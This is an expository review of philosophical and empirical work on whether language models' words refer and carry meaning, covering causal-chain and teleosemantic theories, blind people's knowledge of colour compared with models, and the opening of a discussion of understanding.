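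They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He eventually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Most people would say that Izzy has joined our community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world needn't prevent reference. It helps less in deciding whether a model belongs to the community, because Izzy is a person who wants to get out, and that may be why we count him as a member.

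In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch (2025) tries to fill this gap by asking what it takes to join a chain. Kripke thought that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the speaker they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Koch assumes that models have no mental states and therefore no intentions, so the condition seems to exclude them.

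Koch replies that Kripke's condition is weaker than it seems. People mostly use familiar names automatically, so once they have learned a name, it is enough that they don't intend to change its reference. A system without intentions meets that requirement trivially. Learning a name requires more, because something has to connect the new uses to the earlier ones. Koch argues that a model's design does what an intention does in people, since developers build models to go on using words as the training text uses them. Kripke's condition was meant to exclude cases such as hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark, and Koch thinks that a system built this way excludes them too.

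That last step is slightly overstated, because a model's design doesn't tie it to established uses. If a user asks a chatbot for a story about an aardvark called Napoleon, it will write one. But in that case the user has introduced the new use. Without such a request, the model does tend to continue the old one, which is all Koch's argument needs.

Green (2025) calls this strategy needlessly controversial in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)*. He objects that models don't use words in "just the same way" as people, since they work with vectors and can't see that a beach ball is red. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he was describing what designers build models to do, not how the models do it, and that externalists never required speakers to be able to see what they refer to.

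Green reaches the same conclusion more simply. If you utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, "mbwa" still refers to dogs, as long as you are sensitive to the sentence's grammar. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this a phatic act. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words keep their usual meanings. Koch replies that a phatic act also requires an intention to speak the language, because a cough that happens to sound like "go" isn't the word "go". But Green's condition already excludes the cough, because someone who coughs isn't responding to grammar, so the example doesn't show that a speaker also needs an intention.

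*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's uses of names do not connect to human chains of communication, but that its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false.

### Ants, a parrot and a misprint

Suppose some ants wandering across the sand leave a trail that reads "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Although you could read the trail as a sentence, it isn't about Peano, because nothing connects the ants' movements with him or with anyone who has used his name. Externalists can explain how this trail differs from Luke's text, which has the same shape.

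Even if each word in a sentence has the right history to refer to something, the sentence as a whole may still mean nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a program that copies random words from human texts. Each copied word has the right history, so "Shakespeare" refers to the poet. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string as a whole means nothing, because the words came together only by luck.

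Lederman and Mahowald contrast it with a program that takes a real sentence and changes the name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false, so it means something, although perhaps nobody has written it before. The program keeps the original sentence's structure, but grammar alone isn't enough for meaning, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. They therefore propose that a model's sentences have meaning if the model is causally sensitive to intelligibility, meaning that it produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Current models seem to meet this condition. If so, their sentences have derivative meaning, as a photocopy does, and the models don't need beliefs or intentions.

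*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, objects that a model is sensitive only to statistics. A model trained on English*, an imaginary language with the same sentences as English in the same proportions but wildly different meanings, would end up with exactly the same weights. The weights would surely be the same, but an externalist would expect this. Two speakers on Earth and Twin Earth can be alike inside and still refer to different liquids, so two identical models could produce words that refer to different things.

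A parrot is a harder case than the ants because it has the right sort of history. Suppose a parrot has often heard its owner say "The key is under the mat", and now repeats it to a burglar, who looks there and finds the key. The parrot hasn't told the burglar anything, but it seems natural to say that the words were true, as they would have been on a recording. Lederman and Mahowald give a similar example, in which a page falls out of a biography and blows into a faulty photocopier. They say the "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make the copy. If it sounds absurd that a parrot's words refer, we may be hearing it as a claim about the parrot. So even if "stochastic parrot" were a fair description of a model, the model's words might still refer.

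The parrot can also break the chain. If it learns that squawking "Peano" gets it a peanut, and squawks only for that reason, we would hesitate to say that the sound is still about a mathematician. Reference then depends on why the bird keeps making the sound as well as where it first heard it.

Suppose a newspaper prints "Piano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." If the journalist mistyped the name, the word is a misspelt "Peano" and refers to the man. If a spelling checker replaced the name with a dictionary entry, the newspaper has printed a different word. Stone and Stojnić explain the difference by holding that a person produces whichever word their language system selects, and that the word's history fixes its meaning. Slips of the tongue support this, since someone who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has still said "bat".

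Stone and Stojnić think something in a model can play a similar role, because a model's vectors for a word vary with its context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that "bat" gets the same vector whether it stands for an animal or for sports equipment. This is true only of the vector the model starts with. By the time the model produces its next word, its vectors for the two uses can be quite different.

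### A name that no one has used before

Lederman and Mahowald's own account has trouble explaining names that a model makes up. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

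They suggested a second test, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them, so that even the things named are new. They expected models to succeed but didn't establish how reliably the models do so.

Kripke's theory allows a description to introduce a name, and Koch accepts that a model could introduce one this way. The description in this case is imperfect. GPT-4 also wrote that Starlight was the author of a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, and the most famous one was by the abbé Sieyès, who died in bed in 1836. Robespierre fits best overall, but it isn't obvious whether the best fit is enough, or whether GPT-4 had selected him before it began.

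Lederman and Mahowald look for a human intention that could do the work instead, and consider four:

- *The people who rated the model's answers.* A model without that training could probably invent such names too.
- *The developers.* A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But it would be odd if the same model's words had meaning when one team built it as a chatbot and none when another team built it to measure the probability of sentences.
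- *The user.* A random process could have produced the same prompt, and "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- *The reader.* Lederman and Mahowald find this option the most promising, but a reader can make just as much sense of the same words in wind-blown sand, where they mean nothing.

They conclude that the simplest explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism is the theory that having beliefs and intentions is just behaving in ways that such states explain well. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should therefore count such names as some evidence that models have intentions, and so that the model itself refers to things, not only its output.

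The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the user asked for a code name for a real person, and that request may be enough to make the answer one. Few of us have firm intuitions about what the name would refer to if the prompt had come from a random process. One could also check whom the model had settled on by stopping it after the first sentence about Starlight, asking who she is, and repeating this many times from the same point. If the answer were always Robespierre, that would suggest a stable choice. If it were sometimes Danton, the name may have referred to nobody in particular until later facts narrowed it down.

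### People refer, and perhaps words don't

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from the opposing, internalist tradition, which holds that meaning depends on what happens in the minds of speakers and listeners. In Baggio and Murphy's version, words are something like instructions to the rest of the mind, and only people refer. They think it is a mistake to ask whether "Peano" in a model's output refers, because strictly speaking the word in Luke's text doesn't refer either.

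They point out that Luke's text and the ants' trail give a reader the same data. We treat the text differently because we suspect somebody meant it, and we could be wrong, since a virus might have put it on the phone. But this shows only that we can't always tell whether somebody meant the words. A perfect forgery gives a shopkeeper the same data as a real banknote, but it is still a forgery because of where it came from.

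Their objection about scope is stronger. Histories of use explain reference well for names and for words like "water", but it's unclear what the chain for "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. Words such as "here", "now" and "us" depend on a speaker's situation, and a model doesn't seem to have a location that "here" could refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen don't say that their argument covers only some words, and Koch defends his for names and kind terms. In the reply "I've shortened the table", the history of "table" may connect the word with tables, but it can't determine whether the staff table or the sales table is meant.

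Baggio and Murphy also doubt that a model's inputs can have a history of use. One tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody has a tradition of using "lessness". Lederman and Mahowald have a good answer, which is that a photocopier responds to ink rather than words, but its copies are still meaningful if it reliably reproduces the words on the page.

They then imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. It might be as fluent and accurate as one trained on Wikipedia, but they think this would obviously have no philosophical significance. An externalist, who also distinguishes fluency from reference, can agree that the model's words wouldn't refer, since neither the words nor the trails have any connection with the things people use those words for.

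The two sides nearly agree on the practical question. Baggio and Murphy worry that if we deny any connection between a model's words and the world, we can call its statements true or false only under someone's interpretation. They suggest saying that a model's summary of physics papers is about electrons, because the same sentences from a person would be, without saying that the model or its words refer to electrons. Someone looking for mistakes would check the summary the same way on either view.

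### Whether reference needs an intention

Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: a chatbot's output has meaning, words have meaning only if their producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić, like Koch, reject the second. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third, and say that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires.

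Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second with a case about Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and takes it for a flying mammal. It is really a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. She says, "A bat is stuck in the window," and most people would judge that she has said something false. Her listeners would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, so her statement must be false because she intended the word for the animal.

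Stone and Stojnić describe a case that supports the opposite view. A doctor means to text their child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," but sends the message to a nurse, who gives a patient a test at four. The doctor did not intend to tell the nurse anything. Still, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, and it would be bizarre to reply that the message had no meaning.

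The doctor did intend to say something to somebody, so the case doesn't show that intentions are unnecessary. But Stone and Stojnić can also explain Sita's case without relying on what she intended. She said something false because her language system selected the word for the animal. This explanation requires no intention beyond the process that produced the word, and it allows that a model could produce one word "bat" rather than the other.

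Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a speaker's intention can be implicit, depending on which concept causes the speaker to use the word. They argue that models lack even implicit intentions because training teaches them only correlations between tokens. They hold that when a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal and can fly, there is no fact about whether "bat" means the animal or the club. Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, and so supply an "ersatz" meaning that can still teach them something true.

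An awkward consequence of this view is that, if the sentence says nothing, a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose hasn't stated anything false. The only falsehood is in what the reader pretends it said. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest a milder requirement, some implicit tendency to use words as the community does. They warn against asking more of models than we ask of children, who refer successfully without any clear idea of a speech community. A word might refer even if the model has no intentions in a fuller sense, so whether models have such intentions is a separate question.

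### States that have a function

The arguments so far mostly concern a model's words. Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask whether its internal states are about the world, independently of how anyone interprets them. Coelho Mollo and Millière published their argument in its current form in February 2026. It draws on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function. They set two conditions for referential grounding:

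1. The state stands in an appropriate causal and informational relation to the thing it is about.
2. The state has a history of selection that has given it the function of carrying that information.

The first condition alone is too easy to meet. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent anything. A smoke alarm does, because its makers chose the circuit for the way it responds to smoke. Representations can be mistaken, and the function explains how. The alarm is wrong when burnt toast sets it off, whereas smoke can't be wrong because it simply appears where something is burning.

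A text-only model could meet both conditions roughly as follows. People write that trains from Lyon to Turin cross the Alps because the Alps are between the two cities. An internal state that varies with where cities are helps a model predict such text, so training tends to strengthen it. The state then carries information about geography, through the people who wrote about it, and it exists in the trained model because carrying that information was useful. The model's connection with the Alps is indirect, as is any living person's connection with Napoleon.

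If this is right, images aren't necessary for reference. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add, more surprisingly, that images and a body aren't sufficient either. A camera helps with the first condition but doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose one photographer took most of the horse pictures in a training set and put their name in the corner of each. A model that learns to match pictures with captions could do well by detecting the name, and the state it uses for "horse" would then have the function of tracking that name. A robot could go wrong in the same way if training rewarded it for tracking something in its sensors' signals other than what we intended.

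The theory also answers two objections from Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They observe that not every effect represents its cause, which is why the theory has a second condition. They also say that nothing in a transformer's vectors distinguishes language from amino acids or a fish's brain activity. On a teleosemantic view, the difference lies in what training selected the vectors for, which doesn't have to be visible in the vectors.

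A more serious objection is that pretraining selects states for predicting text, so their function may be to carry information about text. A state that tracks what people write will predict text as well as one that tracks the world when writers are right, and better when they are often wrong. If enough people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a good predictor will give "Sydney" a high probability. Teleosemantics has long had a similar problem with frogs, which snap at flies but also at any small dark thing that moves, so it is hard to say whether the function of their visual system is to detect flies or small dark moving things.

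In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière responded to this mainly by appealing to human feedback. A rater who marks "Sydney" as wrong judges the model's answer by whether it is true rather than by what people usually write. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this training also seem to produce meaningful text. They do, but the text could refer to things in the world because its words already do, even if the model's internal states did not have the function of tracking the world. The published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper claims that language models can meet both conditions without images or a body.

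Human feedback is also an unreliable way to give states the right function. Stone and Stojnić cite research which found that raters often prefer a convincing answer that supports a user's mistake. Training on such ratings selects for answers that please raters, which match the truth only where raters know it or check it. Checking whether a program passes its tests is more reliable, but it covers much less of the world.

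Finally, the theory makes a state's meaning depend on its past. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model, the two models would answer every question alike, but the random one's states would be about nothing because no process had selected them. Some people take this as a refutation, but externalists already accept the same conclusion about the ants.

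### Reference as a profile of uses

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that history matters but thinks the debate oversimplifies reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière speak of representations that "hook onto" things, which suggests a single link between one word and one object. Rhee, a physicist, calls this picture referential atomism. We can't inspect any such link in other people, so we judge that someone is talking about Paris by how they use the word. They distinguish the city in France from the one in Texas, answer questions, accept corrections and refer to the same city again later in the conversation.

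Rhee uses the term "referential profile" for the whole pattern, which includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction. People build theirs partly from experience. A model has only the traces that human practice has left in language, which training turns into numerical relations spread across its weights and activations. The text around "Paris" then determines which of these relations affect the output. Rhee cites research that found features inside models corresponding to particular entities, though he calls this evidence indirect. He concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that comes through language, but denies that they refer as humans do.

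This helps with a problem that a simple appeal to history doesn't solve. Some externalists hold that a name refers to the main causal source of the information associated with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the information a model associates with that name comes from a famous boxer, a bank's chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score would, on this view, be talking about the boxer. On Rhee's account, the conversation determines that the chatbot uses a different part of the profile. Koch's account also helps, since it allows a chatbot to pick up a name from a message and use it with the same reference for the rest of that chat.

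The same goes for "I've shortened the table". The files, the user's request and the chatbot's edit all identify the sales table as the one meant, although the history of the word "table" doesn't. By including discourse context, the externalist account can therefore cover some of the expressions that Baggio and Murphy said it couldn't handle.

But a profile can't be what makes a name refer in every case, because Luke refers to Peano with almost no profile for him. Even a rich profile doesn't settle reference by itself. Speakers on Earth and Twin Earth could draw the same distinctions, make the same inferences and accept the same corrections about "water", and still be talking about different liquids. Rhee therefore keeps the causal history.

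A profile has more to do with how well someone keeps track of what they are talking about. If a chatbot starts a biography of Giuseppe Peano and halfway through credits him with Gödel's theorem, the name can still refer to Peano, which is why the second half is wrong.

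## Sensory experience and words learned from text

If externalists are right, the word "bitter" in a chatbot's reply refers to the same taste as it does in yours, even though the model has never tasted anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that a model's internal states can be about the world even if it was trained without images. But people can refer to things they know very little about, so a learner who has never perceived what a word stands for may still have only part of its meaning.

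Philosophers used to test this suspicion by imagining blind people. John Locke thought that explanation could never make a blind person understand colour. He suggested that a blind person who had learned that marigolds are "yellow" might think the word described the flower's texture. In the 1930s some educational psychologists called blind people's words for colour and light "verbalisms", because they considered them meaningless to the speaker. Later studies suggest that Locke and the psychologists were mostly wrong.

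### What people blind from birth know about appearance

*There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) describes a blind four-year-old whom Landau and Gleitman studied in the 1980s. She held out her hands when told to look, and hid an object in her pocket when asked to stop her mother from seeing it. She also understood that sighted people could perceive colours and that she couldn't.

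To measure the extent of such knowledge in adults, Bedny and colleagues then asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate the similarity of 2,041 pairs of verbs, such as "to peek" and "to stare". For verbs of seeing, the two groups' ratings were indistinguishable. Both groups separated brief looks from long ones, and a steady blaze from a flash. The groups differed on verbs of touch and sound, where the blind participants agreed with one another more than the sighted ones did.

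These ratings capture only how meanings relate to one another. You can report that orange is more like red than like blue without conveying anything about what orange looks like, so the method can't detect whatever seeing adds beyond these relations.

Blind people's knowledge of colour is more mixed. When they rate how similar colours are, some give ratings that match the familiar colour wheel and others give quite different answers. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018), Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found that people blind from an early age share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

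Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested whether blind people learn about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them. They asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour, even though sighted people found colour easiest to put into words. The blind participants seem to have inferred much about shape and texture from what kind of animal each one was, for example giving bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

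A 2021 study by Kim and others found the same pattern for everyday objects. Barratt's *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021) reports that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two stop signs to share a colour and two books not to, and they made similar predictions about invented objects from an imaginary island. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* notes that some blind participants said polar bears are black because they need to absorb heat in the cold. These participants had the colour wrong but understood why animals have colours. Bedny concludes, in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary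 colour facts, which is the opposite of what Locke expected.

Some differences between blind and sighted people remain. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people list fewer perceptual features for animals. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people disagree more about how similar two birds are than about how similar a swamp and a bay are. It adds that sighted people in industrialised societies rely heavily on appearance when they compare animals, whereas experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and ecology. So someone who judges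 the similarity of a crow and a dove differently from a sighted city-dweller doesn't necessarily understand birds less well.

### Colour without eyes

Text-only models show some of the same knowledge. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* that the relations among colour words inside such models partly match the relations among colours as people see them, an early sign that writing preserves some of the structure of perception. They did not expect a complete match, since people use colour words for much besides describing what they see.

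Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 to guess how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, where many colours would help only one of them do its job. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all assigned more colours to objects like the fairy-tale book. Blind participants' answers correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.72 for sighted participants. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted participants.

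The differences within pairs are better evidence of how each group got its answers. GPT-4's differences correlated with those of the blind group (0.60), but not reliably with those of the sighted group (0.23). We would expect this if sighted people partly relied on memories of real books and tape, while blind people and the model had to use what they had learned from language. The explanations for the fairy-tale book also fit this account. One sighted person mentioned the colourful ones at home, and one blind person said that colours grab a child's attention. However, GPT-4 began its explanation for the manual with "Most I've seen", so a model's explanation is a poor guide to where its answer came from.

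This may not be a pure test of learning from text. Hauptman and colleagues describe the GPT-4 they used as trained exclusively on text, but another study, which used a version from about the same time, describes GPT-4 as trained on images as well.

### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

That other study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), covers far more than colour. Xu and colleagues took about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two large surveys, the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. They used seven of the nine Glasgow features, which don't name a particular sense or body part and include how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. The Lancaster Norms cover how strongly people experience something through each of six senses, and through actions with five parts of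 the body. "Flower", for example, has a rating for smell and another for movements of the torso.

Xu and colleagues asked four models the same questions, but changed the wording to how much "human beings" experience each thing, because the models kept replying that they had no body. They then tested whether each model's ratings agreed with a person's less than two people's ratings agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

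| Model | Images in training, according to Xu and colleagues | Non-sensorimotor features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body parts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement was lower for the senses than for the general features, and generally lowest for movement. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for how concrete each word was. To explain the weak results on movement, they suggest that people may write about it less, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. The first explanation is plausible, since a cook writing a recipe will say to knead the dough but rarely describe how the shoulders move.

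To see what difference training on images made, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. The newer models improved most on features closely tied to vision in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to imagine. The strength of a feature's link to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models and 26% between the two Google models.

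This is weaker evidence for the effect of images than it sounds, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. On the person-by-person measure, GPT-4 also closed nearly all of GPT-3.5's gap on taste, which can hardly be learned from photographs. Gemini was trained on images and video and still fell short on all six senses. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, does about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may explain much of the improvement.

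The ratings also measure knowledge about human experience rather than experience itself. Someone born without a sense of smell could accurately rate how strongly people experience a rose by smell, because the answer depends on knowing about people and roses. A low score therefore means that a model knows less than it could about human experience, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model had any experience of its own.

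### Knowing about a feeling and mentioning it

Many words refer to things that people can't see or touch. Trott cites an estimate that any five English words have a 73% chance of including one at least as abstract as "idea". According to one theory, people understand such words through experiences they associate with them, so "art" brings to mind a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested whether models make the same connections. They asked 21 models to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, and sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, internal states and emotion, social matters, and verbal associations. In the original study with people, 32.5% of answers concerned internal states and 26% were verbal associations. For GPT-5.4, Claude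 Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8% to 14% concerned internal states and 45% to 48% were verbal associations.

They also checked whether models and people linked the same words to the same kinds of experience. For each category, they correlated the models' share of answers with people's share across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. The best model reached about 0.38, while two separate groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. The models' score might have been lower because people had answered about German words and the models saw English translations. But a second experiment with other words and participants gave almost the same result (0.37 against 0.92). Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

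The gap shrank when Chlapanis and colleagues directly asked the models to rate how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to things like colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models averaged 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

So the models have much information about feelings that they don't mention in answer to open questions. Similarly, some blind people know the colours of fruit but don't sort fruit by colour, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept of a banana. Chatbots may also give dictionary-like answers because of how developers trained them. Two base models, which hadn't had this chatbot training, matched people somewhat better than their chatbot versions did (0.41 against 0.37, and 0.45 against 0.36), although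 the examples they needed in the prompt may have influenced their answers. Asking three leading models for the first things an ordinary person would think of helped two of them a little, while asking them to recall personal experiences made all three worse.

None of these changes came close to removing the gap, so habit is probably not the whole explanation. The models may connect abstract words with experience less richly than people do, or arrive at the same concept mainly through other words.

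An experiment with extra training helps to show whether language models lack sensory information or have it but use it poorly. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of the senses and movements associated with English words. The training data contained only words and numbers. The model's agreement with people about how words relate on these features rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on an evaluation set of 1,572 words. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement about movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

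Ratings for 2,358 words can't teach a model what the things named by all other words smell and feel like, so these gains must have depended on what it had already learned. Training with the same kind of information in a question-and-answer format barely improved its ratings, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning how to do the rating task. At least part of the gap that Xu and colleagues found may therefore come from how models answer.

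Answering style may not explain the whole gap between the model's ratings and people's. The ratings used in training also gave the model new information about human experience, and even after training, its agreement with people on taste reached only 0.56. A thin concept should show up in many kinds of questions, including ones about unfamiliar cases. For example, a model has a thin concept of kneading if it rates "knead" correctly but can't work out why kneading is hard with a broken wrist. Neither ratings nor lists of properties test that kind of reasoning.

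### What images and robots add

A text-only model and a separate model trained on images usually differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the images. Some researchers therefore compare a language model with a version of the same model given further training on images. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for knowledge of categories, such as the fact that a crow is a bird. The versions trained on images often did better on written questions that required this knowledge. The training had hardly changed the knowledge itself, but had mainly made the models better at using it.

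*A failure of Imagination* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral models. These do better on a task presented as an image than on the same task presented as text, which shows that they have the visual information they need. They fail to use it when the task is in words, though training a model on its own outputs can help. A person who has seen a chessboard can usually picture one when somebody describes a position, but these models seem to have learned to see without learning to picture what a text describes.

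Training on images can also fail to help, or coincide with worse results. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two sizes of the text model Qwen3 with related models trained on images. The text models' answers matched people's slightly better in the listing task and clearly better in the rating task (0.70 against 0.52 for the larger pair). The models in each pair may also differ in other training, so this doesn't show that images did harm. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, but before its extra training, its ratings of how visual things are had a slightly negative correlation with people's.

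Images may matter more for concrete words than for abstract ones. Trott describes a 2018 experiment in which a program used text and pictures to predict which words people would judge similar. It did best when it relied mainly on pictures for concrete words and mainly on text for abstract ones. This is consistent with the weak effect of images in *The Grounding Gap*, whose listing task used only abstract words.

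Robots are the obvious way to supply what models seem to lack most, but there is little evidence about their effect on word meaning. Xu and colleagues mention RT-2, a model that controls a robot, only as a promising direction for future work. A proper test would be to train a copy of a language model on a robot's movements and their results, then compare it with the original to see whether words such as "knead" or "grip" had changed more than words such as "justice". Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the claim that a body would fill in the missing part of these words' meaning is still a reasonable guess.

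### Whether a blind speaker knows what "red" means

Defenders of text-only models often reply, correctly, that nobody says blind people lack the meaning of "red". A blind customer who orders a red coat and gets a green one can rightly complain, because "red" in her order meant red. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of research on the body's role in thought, notes that blind people talk just like sighted people and show no signs of lacking conceptual knowledge.

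A sighted person knows what red looks like, and the customer doesn't. But if that knowledge were part of the word's standing meaning in English, millions of competent speakers would not know an ordinary English word. It makes more sense to say that they know what the word means but lack an experience that most other speakers associate with it. If so, we can't conclude that a text-only model doesn't know what "red" means simply because it has never seen anything.

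The reply supports less than its defenders sometimes suggest. Trott uses the evidence from blind people to question whether understanding language requires direct visual experience, but he says he isn't treating blind people and models as comparable, and he notes that Emily Bender has argued against the analogy at length. Blind people can feel the heat of a fire and the shape of a strawberry, and people around them tell them which things are red. In Harnad's terms, they have grounded plenty of words directly and can use those to learn "red" from descriptions. The studies show that people can understand language without one particular sense, not that anyone could do so without all of them. No study of people could easily show that, and even Izzy, the imagined man who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber, has a body.

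A text-only model therefore lacks something different in kind from what a blind person lacks, even where the two give similar answers about fairy-tale books. A critic can consistently hold that the blind customer knows what "red" means and the model doesn't, but the reason has to be something the customer has besides language, such as her other senses or a life among people who hand her things and tell her their colours. It can't be that the model has never seen red, because the customer hasn't either.

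## Understanding: what a model represents and how reliably it uses it

A reader can know what a sentence means without understanding its subject. Someone with good English and no medical training who reads "The patient has preeclampsia" knows that it reports a condition and can pass the message on to a nurse. The word "preeclampsia" refers to that condition, just as "Peano" in Luke's text referred to Peano. But unlike a doctor, this reader can't say what else the condition causes, which question to ask the patient next, or what will happen without treatment. In the same way, a model's words could have standing meaning and refer to the right things even if the model understood very little. A model could also understand some subjects better than others, such as medicine better than plumbing.

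### Ability, grasp and experience

On one view, understanding preeclampsia means being disposed to handle it well, for example by diagnosing new patients, answering questions and correcting mistakes. A model then understands whatever it handles well across a wide enough range of cases, and good tests could settle whether it does. The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine, nicknamed Blockhead, that looks up every reply in an enormous table of stored conversations. It would behave as well as a person, yet it seems to understand nothing. Nobody could build the whole table, but a model may well have memorised the answers to a particular test.

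Changing a test slightly can reveal how reliably a model tracks beliefs, though the new result may also mislead. In one classic test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3.5 passed this test but failed to recognise that the person would not be misled if the bag were transparent. Other researchers then found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt explained that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. The original test had therefore overstated the model's ability to track beliefs, while the changed test had understated it.

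Another view is that understanding means grasping how things are connected. Some philosophers stress causes, so a doctor's understanding requires knowing what would change if she treated the patient's blood pressure. Others stress the ability to draw new conclusions, or to bring many facts under a few principles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from a broad version of this view. If this view is right, good behaviour is evidence of understanding, but how a model produces that behaviour also matters, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out how it does so.

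On a third view, understanding involves a conscious experience, like the one you have when you hear the news in a language you speak but not in one you don't. If understanding requires such an experience, test scores and discoveries about a model's internal states could show that the model understands only if they also showed that it is conscious, and nobody knows how to show that.

However, the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to how much someone grasps. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people who feel sure they understand a familiar mechanism often find that they know only fragments when they try to explain it. A tired doctor may also make the right diagnosis for the right reasons without any feeling of insight. The experiments below provide evidence about ability and grasp, which are what a patient relies on, and leave the question of experience open.

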